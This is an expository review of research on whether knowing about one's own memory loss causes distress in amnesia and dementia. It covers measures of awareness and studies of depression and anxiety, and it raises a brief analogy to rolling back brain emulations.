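# Awareness of One's Own Memory Loss as a Cause of Distress in Amnesia

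## Amnesia, awareness of it, and how awareness is measured

Amnesia is a severe loss of memory that follows damage or disease in the brain. It takes two forms, and most patients have some of each. Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new memories after the damage begins. A person with it can follow a conversation but remember nothing of it ten minutes later. Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before the damage began, which may cover a few hours or several decades.

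People with amnesia vary widely in how much they suffer. Some are placid or even cheerful, while others spend years in fear or grief, and it isn't obvious why. Perhaps the loss itself causes the distress, because someone who cannot connect this minute with the last may feel lost whether or not they can say what is wrong. Perhaps the distress comes from knowing about the loss, in which case a person who never finds out is spared. Or the main cause may be mood, surroundings, or the damage's other effects on the brain. All of these could be partly true of the same patient, which is much of why the question is hard to settle.

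The question also applies to emulations, which are hypothetical computer models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to reproduce their minds. Restoring an emulation to an earlier saved state, called rollback, erases its memories of everything it has experienced since. The question is whether the emulation would be distressed mainly because it knew about the rollback.

### Where the damage lies

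The best-known form of amnesia comes from damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe. In 1953 surgeons removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a man known as H.M., whose epilepsy had not responded to other treatment. According to *Remote Memory in Epilepsy*, the surgery left him with severe anterograde amnesia and moderate retrograde amnesia that varied with the age of the memories.

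In Korsakoff's syndrome, a shortage of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after heavy drinking and poor diet, damages the diencephalon, a region at the centre of the brain that includes the thalamus. Patients have severe anterograde amnesia and milder retrograde amnesia, and many confabulate, producing false memories without intending to deceive. They also tend not to recognise their problems, as Fidder, Veenhuizen and colleagues (2023) note in *Impaired Awareness in People with Severe Alcohol-Related Cognitive Deficits Including Korskoff's Syndrome*.

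In Alzheimer's disease, the damage begins in the medial temporal lobe, around the hippocampus, years before anyone notices a symptom. Before dementia, many patients pass through mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that does not yet prevent independent living.

In *Dissecting medial temporal lobe from diencephalic sub-volumes*, Soussi, Chauveau and colleagues (2026) scanned 18 people with Korsakoff's syndrome and 24 with Alzheimer's dementia. Both groups averaged 2.9 items out of 16 on a test of delayed recall, compared with 12.9 for healthy people. The two groups did not differ reliably in how much hippocampus they had lost, but the Korsakoff patients had lost far more of the mediodorsal thalamus and of the fibre tract that feeds the thalamus. Two people can therefore have equally poor memory from different brain damage. This matters for distress because the damage may also have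 impaired different abilities besides memory, including the ability to notice that memory has failed.

### Why nobody remembers forgetting

A healthy person who forgets a name usually notices, because they remember having known it. When a conversation leaves no trace in the memory of someone with anterograde amnesia, they have no such cue that they have forgotten it, and the last hour does not feel missing.

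In *The Abyss*, the neurologist Oliver Sacks (2007) concluded that "one cannot have direct knowledge of one's own amnesia" and can only infer it from evidence outside memory. His examples are the look on people's faces when one has said the same thing half a dozen times, a coffee cup that turns out to be empty, and a diary with entries in one's own handwriting.

Learning of one's amnesia from such a clue takes several steps, and amnesia can interrupt any of them. The person has to notice the empty cup, then pick the right explanation, since somebody else might have drunk the coffee. Sacks thought that most patients guess plausibly at this step, though Clive Wearing, an English musicologist with a memory span of seconds, always concluded that he had only just woken up. Finally, the person has to remember the conclusion, and a patient who correctly infers the amnesia from one cup may forget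 both the conclusion and the reasoning before seeing another.

Psychologists have included this last difficulty in a theory called the Cognitive Awareness Model, which Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026) review in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*. In this model, a person stores a picture of their own abilities, and the brain compares each performance with the picture and updates the picture when the two disagree. If damage disrupts the comparison, the person doesn't notice their mistakes. Someone whose storage is disrupted does notice a mistake, perhaps with some embarrassment, but their picture of themselves doesn't change. Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020) examine this result in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, which discusses people with Alzheimer's disease who still judge themselves by what they could do before they fell ill. It is not yet known how much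 of this comes from failed comparison and how much from failed storage.

Retrograde loss is easier to notice. Someone who tries to recall this morning and finds nothing can tell that a memory is missing, because they know there was a morning. Transient global amnesia, a sudden attack of anterograde and retrograde amnesia that clears within 24 hours, is a clear example. The *Guideline "Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)" of the German Society of Neurology* attributes part of the patients' perplexity to their inability to reconstruct the preceding hours or days.

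Most people with lasting damage, though, learn of their impairment from others. *The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale*, a paper on severe brain injury, describes patients' understanding that a function is impaired as coming mostly from the feedback of relatives or clinicians. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of knowing, because the knowledge tends to arrive as bad news from someone who is visibly worried, and the patient may be reacting to that person's worry.

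### From unawareness to insight

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own impairment caused by brain disease or injury. Denial, in the strict sense, is a motivated refusal to acknowledge the impairment, so it requires at least some awareness of it. The two can sound identical. *Unraveling impaired awareness* reports interviews with people who had dementia, Korsakoff's syndrome or Huntington's disease (an inherited brain disorder). One participant with dementia said, "I am not ill. I don't feel ill." The researchers classified this as denial, but they were categorising what people said, and the quote doesn't show whether the person had a motive for saying it. Other participants minimised their problems, blamed them on something else, or seemed resigned to them.

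Insight, the recognition that one's own memory is impaired, can be absent, partial or full. Researchers also call it awareness of deficit. Sacks describes a profoundly amnesic man who, within a few minutes, took him for a friend, a customer in his delicatessen, a kosher butcher and another doctor. The patient did not think anything was wrong.

People in the middle of an attack of transient global amnesia are hard to class as either aware or unaware of their condition. *Awareness of disease state without explicit knowledge of memory failure* reports on 20 patients questioned during the acute phase. They knew they were ill but could not identify memory as the problem, and they overestimated how well their memory was working. They were still more worried, more anxious and lower in mood than healthy people.

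*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* describes a man known as R, who was partly aware of his memory loss. Asked what it was like to be him, he replied that he was "a normal person with a bad memory". He knew that his memory was impaired but not how badly. He never rated his memory problems as extremely severe, and five of the eight questions on which he and his clinicians disagreed most were about memory. The most aware people recognise both that their memory is failing and how badly.

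Awareness also differs in kind. Sigala and colleagues set out an older scheme by the psychologist Bruce Crosson and his co-workers, which separates three sorts of knowledge:

- Intellectual awareness is knowing the general fact. A woman says, correctly, that her memory is poor.
- Emergent awareness is noticing a single failure as it happens. She realises halfway through a story that she has already told it.
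- Anticipatory awareness is predicting failures to come. She writes down the doctor's instructions because she expects to lose them.

Crosson's group arranged these kinds of awareness as a pyramid in which each requires those beneath it, with knowledge of the general fact of impairment at the bottom. Joan Toglia and Ursula Kirk later dropped the hierarchy, and in their model a person can notice a mistake while making it without any standing knowledge of being impaired. Their model seems to fit amnesia better, since a patient may not retain that knowledge. Standing knowledge of the loss could sustain grief, whereas noticing a failure and then forgetting it might cause a moment's alarm many times a day. A study that measures only one of these kinds of awareness could easily miss the effect of the other.

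### How many people are unaware

Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues (2025), in *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias*, report the usual estimate that between 20% and 80% of patients with Alzheimer's dementia have anosognosia, and more if milder forms are counted. They attribute the wide range to differences in method and in how ill the patients were. Nobody has yet produced precise figures for each method or stage.

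Severity certainly contributes to unawareness. *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* (Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues, 2021) pooled 18 studies. On awareness, people with the memory-impaired form of mild cognitive impairment scored 0.56 standard deviations (a measure of the spread of scores) below healthy people, and people with mild Alzheimer's dementia scored 1.39 below. A clinic that sees patients late in the disease will therefore report more unawareness than one that sees them early.

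The percentage of patients counted as unaware also depends on the cut-off, because awareness comes in degrees. One questionnaire that Fidder and colleagues used with Korsakoff patients gives scores of up to 120. A score above 28 counts as moderately impaired awareness, and a score above 51 as severely impaired. A patient who scores 40 therefore counts as unaware under the lower cut-off but not the higher one. Much of the spread from 20% to 80% comes from researchers counting different things in different people, rather than from uncertainty around a single true figure.

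### Three ways to measure awareness

The simplest method is a clinician rating. The clinician talks to the patient, and usually to a caregiver, then assigns a grade. In *The Persistence of the Self over Time*, for instance, patients scored 2 if they acknowledged their memory problems and their severity, 1 if they admitted to some trouble but thought it normal for their age, and 0 if they denied any problem. The Clinical Insight Rating Scale is slightly more detailed. The clinician gives separate scores, from 0 (full insight) to 2 (none), for the patient's awareness of the reason for the visit, the cognitive problems, the practical problems and whether things are getting worse.

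Clinicians who use this scale agree closely; *Anosognosia in Early- and Late-Onset Dementia and Its Association With Neuropsychiatric Symptoms* cites a correlation of 0.91 between raters. But this agreement shows only that they apply the same standard. The scale also gives a single grade for overall awareness, which cannot show that a patient may be well aware of one impairment and unaware of another. Some patients do not recognise their own depression, a condition researchers call affective anosognosia.

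The second method, patient-informant discrepancy, uses a calculated score instead of the clinician's impression. The patient and someone who knows them well separately answer the same questions about the patient, and the discrepancy score is the difference between their answers. The Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia has 30 such questions, each scored from 0 (the difficulty never occurs) to 3 (it always occurs), and researchers subtract the patient's total from the caregiver's. An invented version with five questions shows how the scoring works.

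| Difficulty | Patient's answer | Daughter's answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets appointments | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Repeats the same question | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Mislays belongings | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Loses the thread of a conversation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes mistakes with money | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 11 | 8 |

The discrepancy score is 11 − 3 = 8, out of a possible 15. A score near zero would mean that the patient and daughter agree, and a negative score would mean that the patient reports more trouble than the daughter does.

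The method uses the daughter's report as the standard of truth, though it may be inaccurate. Cacciamani and colleagues warn that anxiety, depression, the burden of care and personality can all distort an informant's report. If the daughter is exhausted and marks every difficulty one point higher wherever the scale allows, her total becomes 14 and the score rises to 11, although the patient's awareness has not changed. The score also does not show what share of the difficulties the patient acknowledges. A second patient with a total of 7 and an informant total of 15 would also score 8, despite acknowledging nearly half of the difficulties, compared with about a quarter for the first patient.

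The patient's ratings also have a weakness, because patients must remember forgetting appointments to report how often they do it. *Subjective memory measures* notes that memory deficits can bias such answers in either direction. A patient who reports few failures may sincerely not know about them, or may be repeating an old opinion of their memory that nothing has corrected.

The Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia can also bias studies of distress, because one section covers changes in interests and mood. Patients who report low mood raise their own scores, which narrows the gap with the caregiver's score and makes them appear more aware. More than a dozen of the 46 studies that Gallingani and colleagues collected used this questionnaire. In those that correlated the full score with depression, some of the association may come from the questions about interests and mood.

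The third method, performance discrepancy, needs no informant. Patients estimate how well they will do before a test or how well they did after it, and the researcher compares the estimate with the result. In *Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues (2018) had patients rate their performance from 0 (very poor) to 4 (very good) after each of several tests, converted the actual results to the same scale, and subtracted them from the patients' ratings. A score of +4 meant complete overestimation and −4 complete underestimation.

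This gives an objective standard, but people may find it hard to judge themselves on an unfamiliar task. Someone can misjudge their performance on a word list and still have a fair idea of how they manage at home. The subtraction also creates a bias, because a patient with the lowest possible result cannot underestimate it. Any error has to count as overestimation, so the worst performers will tend to look the least aware. Tondelli and colleagues found that patients with poorer results had higher discrepancy scores on every test, but it is hard to tell how much of this reflects poorer awareness rather than the way the scores are calculated.

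They also gave all three measures to the same 27 patients. The clinician rating and the informant discrepancy agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61. Of the five performance scores, only the one from a test of planning and self-control correlated reliably with the informant discrepancy, and none correlated reliably with the clinician rating. The psychologists Kristín Hannesdóttir and Robin Morris had found a similar pattern in an earlier study of 92 people with Alzheimer's disease. Most likely, clinicians and relatives pick up a patient's standing beliefs about themselves, while performance measures reflect judgement in the moment.

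### Feeling of knowing

Metamemory is the knowledge and monitoring of one's own memory. Psychologists studied it in healthy people long before they studied it in patients, and that work produced the feeling-of-knowing judgement, a more exact version of performance discrepancy. The judgement is a person's prediction that they will recognise an answer they cannot now recall.

In the task used by Bastin, Giacomelli and colleagues (2021) in *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, participants studied 20 pairs of words for five seconds each. They then saw the first word of each pair and tried to recall the second. Whether or not they recalled it, they answered yes or no when asked if they would recognise it later. Finally, they tried to pick each second word from a set of five. Only words that a participant had failed to recall counted towards the score, because participants can easily predict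 that they will recognise a word they have just recalled.

Imagine a participant who fails to recall 16 of the words.

| | Later picks the right word | Later picks a wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted "yes" | 6 | 4 |
| Predicted "no" | 2 | 4 |

Ten predictions were correct: the six "yes" answers that success followed and the four "no" answers that failure followed. The other six were wrong. The Hamann coefficient sums this up as

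(correct predictions − wrong predictions) ÷ all predictions = (10 − 6) ÷ 16 = 0.25.

It runs from −1 (every prediction is wrong) through 0 (half are right) to +1 (all are right). The healthy older people in Bastin and colleagues' study averaged 0.29, so the invented participant is fairly ordinary. Patients who later developed Alzheimer's disease averaged close to zero.

The table also shows the direction of the errors, which the coefficient does not. This participant wrongly said "yes" four times and "no" twice, so the errors lean towards overconfidence. Hallam, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?*, separate this overall lean from the ability to tell one item from another. A person can do well on one and poorly on the other.

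The Hamann coefficient does not distinguish very well between patients who can predict which words they will get right and patients who only believe that their memory is bad. Suppose a patient picks the right word only three times in 16, about what guessing among five options would give. If they predict "no" every time, 13 predictions are correct and three are wrong, which gives a coefficient of 0.63. The patient can get this high score from a general belief that their memory is bad, without distinguishing one word from another.

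In practice, patients' general beliefs about their memory do not seem to match the accuracy of their item-by-item judgements. Bastin and colleagues also gave their participants an everyday memory questionnaire that drew on an informant. Among the 23 patients who later developed Alzheimer's disease, questionnaire scores were not reliably related to feeling-of-knowing accuracy. The questionnaire classed 18 of these patients as unaware of their memory problems and five as aware, but the aware patients were not detectably better at predicting what they would recognise. Five people are too few to rule out a difference. Still, a study that measures awareness by questionnaire and finds more distress in its "aware" patients has not shown that those patients noticed their failures as they happened.

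## The view that knowing about the loss causes the distress

The simplest explanation of distress in amnesia is that people are upset because they know they have lost their memory. Severe memory loss can end a career and strain a marriage, and most people who learn of such a misfortune grieve over it. On this view, some people with very poor memories are cheerful because they don't know about the loss.

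### How knowledge could lead to distress

A hypothetical bookkeeper of 58 misses two meetings in a month. The lapses don't distress her unless she notices them, probably because a colleague tells her. She then has to decide why she missed the meetings. If she blames a busy month, she may feel embarrassed and carry on. If the lapses continue, she may conclude that her memory is failing and will not recover. She then realizes that she may have to give up her job, rely on her husband for things she used to do herself, and stop being the person everyone in the office goes to with questions. She becomes sad about what she has lost and anxious about what is coming.

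Azocar, Livingston and Huntley (2021), in *The Association Between Impaired Awareness and Depression, Anxiety, and Apathy*, suggest that depression in Alzheimer's disease may be a reaction to memory problems and daily difficulties, and perhaps "anticipatory grief" at losing a former identity. They don't think this rules out a biological cause, since the disease could also lower mood directly.

The process can stop at any step. Anosognosia stops it at the start. A man may notice every lapse but stay calm because he puts them down to age. A retired woman whose family already manages her money may accept the diagnosis and find that it changes little. The view therefore allows that some people who know of their memory loss won't be distressed, but it implies that when two groups have lost about the same amount, the group that knows more about its loss will on average be more distressed. The distress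 should also begin after the loss and be about it.

### Awareness and depression

Researchers have mostly tested this view by measuring awareness and mood in the same patients at about the same time. Of the 46 studies that Gallingani and colleagues collected, 28 examined depression in Alzheimer's disease, six in Parkinson's disease and one in frontotemporal dementia. Seven of the Alzheimer's studies found no link between awareness and depression. Three found more depression in the less aware patients, though two of these found it only when an informant rated the patient's mood. Most of the remaining 18 or so found that the more aware patients were more depressed.

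The seven null results include the two largest Alzheimer's samples in which anyone measured depression, with 750 and 321 patients. In the sample of 321, the correlation between unawareness and depression was 0.07, which is close to zero. If awareness had a strong effect on mood in most patients, samples this large should have shown it. Two of the other null results are weaker evidence because they come from samples of 21 patients, which could easily miss a real link.

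Azocar and colleagues restricted their review to mild and moderate Alzheimer's disease and graded the quality of each study. Twenty-three of the 27 studies they reviewed measured depression.

| Quality of study | More depression in more aware patients | No link | Less depression in more aware patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 2 |

The better studies favour the view. Ten of the 13 found the predicted link, compared with three of the ten weaker ones. These counts are slightly uncertain because the two reviews differ on two of the studies. Azocar and colleagues list a Brazilian study of 89 patients as supporting the link and a Japanese study of 42 as finding the reverse. Gallingani and colleagues do the opposite, but the totals are the same either way.

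In the 13 supporting studies, Azocar and colleagues report correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between awareness and depression. Squaring these gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is 9% to 49%. The upper figure is probably too high, because it comes from a study of only 12 patients, and small samples often produce extreme results by chance. A study of 141 patients found correlations of 0.46 in mild disease and 0.36 in moderate disease, and one of 84 patients found 0.29, which puts the shared variation between 8% and 21%. The correlations in the study of 141 may also be too high, because it used the Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia, whose questions about mood make depressed patients look more aware. Even if awareness caused the whole correlation, most of the differences in depression between patients would have other causes.

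Some findings fit this view. In a Taiwanese study of 55 patients, depression was associated with awareness of memory problems but not of behavioural ones, as expected if people are grieving over their memory. Another study compared 142 people with early-onset Alzheimer's disease and 126 with late-onset disease, and found a stronger link between awareness and depression in the younger group. Younger patients are more likely to have a job and a family to support, so the same knowledge has worse implications for them.

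In Parkinson's disease, the results mostly link awareness of impairment to low mood, though two of the six studies measured complaints about thinking and memory rather than awareness. Researchers have also found the link in people with mild cognitive impairment. But one Austrian study found it in healthy people too, who had no impairment to be aware of. Their low mood may have made their memory seem worse to them than it was, and the same could be true of some patients.

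A more recent study, *Association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in Alzheimer’s disease dementia patients* (Fawzy, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found no link between awareness and depression. It compared 59 patients who were aware of their memory decline with 53 who were not. People close to the patients reported depression in 32% of the aware group and 40% of the unaware group, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the research programme that supplied the patients had excluded anyone who scored 6 or more on a 15-point depression scale, so the study would have missed many of the patients whom awareness had made miserable, if there were any.

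### Awareness and anxiety

Anxiety should matter at least as much as depression, since people with incurable memory loss have much to fear, but few researchers have measured anxiety. Azocar and colleagues found only four studies, with 40 to 107 participants each, and in all four the less aware patients were less anxious. Gallingani and colleagues also cite four studies, including three of the same ones, so the two reviews cover five studies in total.

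These studies found modest correlations. The correlation was about 0.3 in a French study of 88 patients. Jacus (2017), in *Awareness, apathy, and depression in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment*, found one of about 0.4 in 20 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 20 with mild cognitive impairment. The two groups differed on every cognitive measure but not reliably in awareness, depression or anxiety. Across all 40 patients, though, those with poorer awareness were less depressed. Mood therefore seems to have been more closely related to awareness than to the severity of the impairment. The sample is too small to estimate the strength of this relationship precisely, since the odds ratio for depression was 4.8 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 21.6.

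Awareness was linked to anxiety but not to depression in two of the five studies, the French study and one with 101 participants. In the latter, the least aware group was less anxious than a group with moderate awareness. Some people who know about their impairment may worry about it without becoming depressed, but there are too few studies to tell.

Some similar evidence comes from people with no measurable impairment. Cacciamani and colleagues describe a study in which people who complained about their memory reported more anxiety and depression than people who did not complain but whose informants had noticed a decline.

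### The IDEAL study

The fullest comparison of aware and unaware people comes from IDEAL, a British research programme on living well with dementia. In *Does awareness of condition help people with mild-to-moderate dementia to live well?*, Alexander, Martyr and colleagues (2021) analysed interviews with 917 people with dementia who lived at home. Just over half had Alzheimer's disease. The researchers defined awareness entirely from the participants' own answers, which avoids bias from informants.

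An interviewer first asked nine questions about difficulties and changes typical of dementia. The 83 people who acknowledged none of them formed the low-awareness group. Everyone else went on to more detailed questions, and the high-awareness group consisted of the 103 people who met four conditions:

- They used a diagnostic term for their condition, rather than calling it forgetfulness, for instance.
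- They could give the diagnosis their doctor had made.
- They attributed the condition to changes in the brain or to a physical illness.
- They expected it to get worse.

These conditions closely resemble the steps of the proposed mechanism. Anyone who met all four had recognised the problem, identified its cause and understood that it would not go away.

Participants also answered a ten-question depression scale, on which a score of 4 or more counted as depressed mood. In the low-awareness group, 8.4% reached that score, compared with 38.8% of the high-awareness group. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and type of dementia, the odds of depressed mood were 4.5 times as high in the high-awareness group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 11.9). The high-awareness group also gave less favourable answers about themselves and their lives. In the table, higher scores are better, and the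 last column divides each difference between the groups by the standard deviation of the whole sample.

| Average score | Low awareness | High awareness | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 31.4 | 28.9 | 0.65 |
| Optimism | 16.4 | 14.2 | 0.61 |
| Self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to cope) | 31.8 | 27.4 | 0.80 |
| Well-being | 71.3 | 55.7 | 0.75 |
| Quality of life | 41.0 | 35.3 | 0.96 |
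| Satisfaction with life | 29.0 | 23.2 | 0.94 |

The comparison also counts against the idea that the loss itself causes most of the distress. The low-awareness group reported better moods and a better quality of life, even though they had apparently lost more. They averaged 65 points out of 100 on a general test of cognition, compared with 71 for the other group, and did worse on its memory section. Their caregivers rated them as less able to manage everyday tasks.

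About 30% of the 731 people with intermediate awareness had depressed mood, which is much closer to the figure for the high-awareness group than for the low-awareness group. Most of the difference is therefore between people who acknowledge no difficulties and people who acknowledge some. People who knew their diagnosis and expected to get worse were only a little more likely to have depressed mood. This is surprising if the distress comes from working out what the loss means, although people may understand that their lives are becoming more limited without being able to name the disease.

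Alexander and colleagues considered whether depressed people might describe everything gloomily, including their own condition. When they adjusted for depressed mood, high awareness still went with lower quality of life, well-being and satisfaction. They concluded that people were appraising their situation rather than showing a negative bias. But the adjustment was crude. It only separated people above the depression cut-off from people below it, so low mood below the cut-off could still have affected all of a person's answers. The high-awareness group also scored higher on neuroticism, a lasting tendency to worry and feel low, and nobody had measured the participants' personalities before they fell ill.

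Awareness of the condition did not fully determine who had depressed mood. In the high-awareness group, 61 of the 103 people did not have depressed mood, while seven of the 83 people in the low-awareness group did. The researchers had no record of what each person had been told about the diagnosis, or how, so they could not explain why some people took the knowledge much better than others.

### Dysthymia and psychological symptoms

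Supporters of this view emphasize the kind of depression that accompanies awareness. In *Prevalence and correlates of dysthymia and major depression* (1995), Migliorelli and colleagues interviewed 103 people with Alzheimer's disease and diagnosed major depression in 23% and dysthymia, a milder but long-lasting low mood, in 28%. The patients with dysthymia were more aware of their intellectual deficits than those with major depression or no depression.

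Dysthymia usually started after the dementia did and was more common in the early stages of dementia. Half of the patients with major depression had become depressed before the dementia began, and major depression was about equally common at every stage. Migliorelli and colleagues therefore suggested that dysthymia may be an emotional reaction to cognitive decline, while major depression may have biological causes.

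This supports the view because dysthymia usually came after the memory loss, as a reaction to the loss would. The finding also makes it harder to argue that depression merely makes people complain more about their memory. If it did, the patients with major depression, the more severe condition, should have seemed the most aware, and they did not.

However, the stage of the disease could explain part of the result. Dysthymia and awareness of deficits might go together simply because both are more common early on. Against this, the depressed and non-depressed patients did not differ significantly in their cognitive deficits. Another study by Migliorelli and colleagues, which Gallingani and colleagues include in their review, found less dysthymia among patients with anosognosia in a sample of 73. Some patients may have taken part in both studies, so it is unclear how far this is independent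 confirmation.

There is less evidence on symptoms. Gallingani and colleagues list a study by Troisi and colleagues of 42 people with Alzheimer's disease, in which more aware patients scored higher on the psychological symptoms of depression, such as sadness, guilt and hopelessness, but not on bodily symptoms, such as poor sleep, loss of appetite and lack of energy. An old or ill person may sleep badly or eat little without being unhappy. Sadness and hopelessness are usually about something, and for someone who knows that their memory is failing, the failure is an obvious possible reason for them.

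This result could appear even if knowledge of the memory loss had no effect on mood. A clinician can learn about weight loss from the scales or a caregiver but usually has to ask the patient about guilt or hopelessness. A patient with affective anosognosia would not report those feelings, and so would score low on the psychological symptoms without being any happier.

### Amnesia that does not progress

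Nearly all of these group data come from people with dementia, most of whom have Alzheimer's disease, so it is risky to apply the results to stable amnesia. People who know they have Alzheimer's disease can expect to get steadily worse and eventually need care, so their distress may be more about the future than about the memory they have already lost. They may also be grieving over other abilities that the disease has damaged. People with stable amnesia have less decline to dread, although they may have to live with the loss for decades.

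The main group study of awareness and mood in a condition closer to stable amnesia gives the view little support. *Awareness and its relationships with neuropsychiatric symptoms in people with Korsakoff syndrome* (Gerridzen, Joling and colleagues, 2019) covered 215 residents of specialised Dutch nursing homes, all with Korsakoff's syndrome or another alcohol-related cognitive disorder. The researchers measured awareness by the gap between residents' and nurses' ratings of 30 everyday tasks. The nurses also reported whether each resident had shown low mood or anxiety in the past month.

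Low mood and anxiety were least common among the most aware residents, whereas they should have been most common in that group if knowledge causes distress. Nurses reported one or both in 42% of residents whose awareness was intact or mildly impaired, 59% of those with moderately impaired awareness and 49% of those with severely impaired awareness. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, length of stay and cognitive functioning, the groups did not differ reliably in these symptoms. Only apathy was still related to awareness. Gerridzen and colleagues nevertheless suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that unawareness might protect people with Korsakoff's syndrome from depression.

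The study is an imperfect test of the view. The questions covered tasks such as handling money and controlling one's temper as well as memory, so a resident could count as fairly aware without understanding that they had amnesia. The residents had also lived in the homes for almost seven years on average, so any grief they felt on discovering their condition may have faded long before the study.

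The residents' own answers fit the view better than the nurses' ratings do. Fidder and colleagues analysed the same 215 people, adding a questionnaire in which residents rated their satisfaction with life. Residents with poorer awareness reported a higher quality of life, and this was one of the five strongest links among the 20 variables in the analysis. Awareness still had no direct link with the nurses' ratings of depression or anxiety. The more aware residents may have been unhappy in ways the nurses did not see. But residents who overrate their ability to cook and manage money may also overrate how well their lives are going, and this study cannot separate the two explanations.

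## The view that mood and self-protection decide how much loss people report

The correlations between awareness and distress do not show which causes which. People may be miserable because they know their memory is failing. But misery could also make people judge their memory more harshly, so that they report more failures and score as more aware. And someone who could not bear the truth may deny it, so that the threat of distress makes them appear unaware.

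### How low mood can pass for insight

Suppose the invented patient with a discrepancy score of 8 becomes depressed and rates all five difficulties one point higher. The score falls to 3, and the patient now counts as much more aware, despite having learned nothing new about their memory.

In someone with dementia, memory complaints caused by low mood are hard to tell from real insight, because even a patient who is pessimistic about everything does have a poor memory. The two are easier to separate in depressed people without dementia. Kahn and colleagues found in 1975 that depressed elderly people's memory complaints were more closely related to the severity of their depression than to their performance on memory tests.

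If low mood explains the complaints, they should ease when mood lifts, even if memory has not improved. They should also be indiscriminate, covering intact abilities as well as impaired ones. The view that knowledge causes distress predicts neither. In the Taiwanese study of Alzheimer's disease, depression was associated with awareness of memory problems but not of behavioural ones, which suggests that the complaints are not wholly indiscriminate.

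### When mood improves and memory gets worse

In electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), doctors pass a current through the brain of an anaesthetised patient to cause a seizure. The treatment often relieves severe depression but also causes temporary amnesia, so mood may improve as memory gets worse. Complaints about memory should then increase if they depend on knowledge of the loss, but decrease if they depend on mood. In 1963 Cronholm and Ottosson found that patients who had improved often denied any memory impairment, although tests showed one. This fits the view that mood decides what people report, but the patients may also have forgotten their memory failures.

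Squire, Wetzel and Slater (1979), in *Memory Complaint After Electroconvulsive Therapy*, tried to separate the two influences with an 18-item questionnaire. Thirty-five depressed patients completed it before, one week after and about six months after a course of ECT with electrodes on both sides of the head. They rated each ability against how it had been before they fell ill, from −4 (worse than ever before) to +4 (better than ever before).

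| | Average rating | Pattern of complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Before ECT | −0.8 | About equally low on every item |
| One week after | −1.4 | Lower on some items than on others |
| Six months after | −0.8 | Uneven in the same way as at one week |

Before treatment, the patients marked down their ability to follow a conversation about as much as their ability to retain what they had learned. A week after treatment, their rating for following a conversation had changed less than any other. Many of the ratings that had dropped most concerned learning and delayed recall, which amnesia typically impairs. The average rating was the same before treatment and six months after it, but the complaints were different, and a study that used only the total would have missed this.

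Formal tests generally show that memory has largely recovered by six months after ECT. But the patients still rated their memory worse than before treatment on the nine items that ECT had affected most. The tests may have missed a real loss, or the patients may have formed a low opinion of their memory during the amnesia and kept it after they recovered.

Amnesia after electroconvulsive therapy is temporary, and it occurs in people who have recently been depressed. In 1988 Squire and Zouzounis compared amnesic patients with depressed patients and found that the two groups rated their own memories differently. If low mood caused all memory complaints, the two groups should have given similar ratings.

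However, other researchers have not always been able to separate the two kinds of complaint. In *Subjective memory complaints prior to and following electroconvulsive therapy* (1996), depressed patients received brief-pulse ECT, which generally causes less amnesia than older forms. Within a week of finishing treatment, they rated their memory much better than they had before it. At every assessment, the more depressed patients rated their memory lower. The items meant to detect amnesia and those meant to detect depression did not differ in their sensitivity to either.

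In the most recent results, mood has a smaller role. Goegan, Hasey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Short Term and Long Term Subjective and Objective Cognitive Outcomes*, followed 100 people who had ECT at a Canadian outpatient clinic. Before treatment, patients' opinions of their memory were unrelated to their scores on memory tests and only weakly related to depression, with a correlation of −0.24. That correlation may be too low because nearly everyone was severely depressed, so depression scores varied little. Patients whose mood improved fastest in the first half of treatment also gained the most confidence in their memory, but the change in mood accounted for only about 7% of the variation. Two to four weeks after treatment, it no longer predicted how much their opinion of their memory had changed. Even patients whose depression had responded to ECT kept rating their memory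 as worse than before they fell ill, though only 19 of the 100 were still in the study after a year.

Low mood therefore seems to make people think worse of their memory, but probably not by enough to explain most of the loss they report. It also doesn't explain why Migliorelli's patients with dysthymia were more aware of their deficits than those with major depression.

### Functional cognitive disorder

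Some people are badly troubled by memory failures that tests do not confirm. Clinicians call this functional cognitive disorder when no other condition explains the symptoms better and the patient shows positive signs of internal inconsistency. Ball, McWhirter and colleagues (2020), in *Functional cognitive disorder*, use that term for an ability that fails when the person concentrates on it but works well at other times. For example, a patient may recall more of a list after a delay than when first learning it. Ball and colleagues stress that the patients are not pretending. They put the disorder at 12% to 56% of new referrals to specialist memory clinics, a wide range partly because definitions differ.

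Larner (2021), in *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)*, describes functional cognitive disorder as the mirror image of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease. Patients can often recount in detail the very occasions when they say their memory failed. Mavroudis, Petridis and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Cognitive Disorder*, cite a study in which these patients spoke about their memory problems for a median of 124 seconds, compared with 42 seconds for people with neurodegenerative disease.

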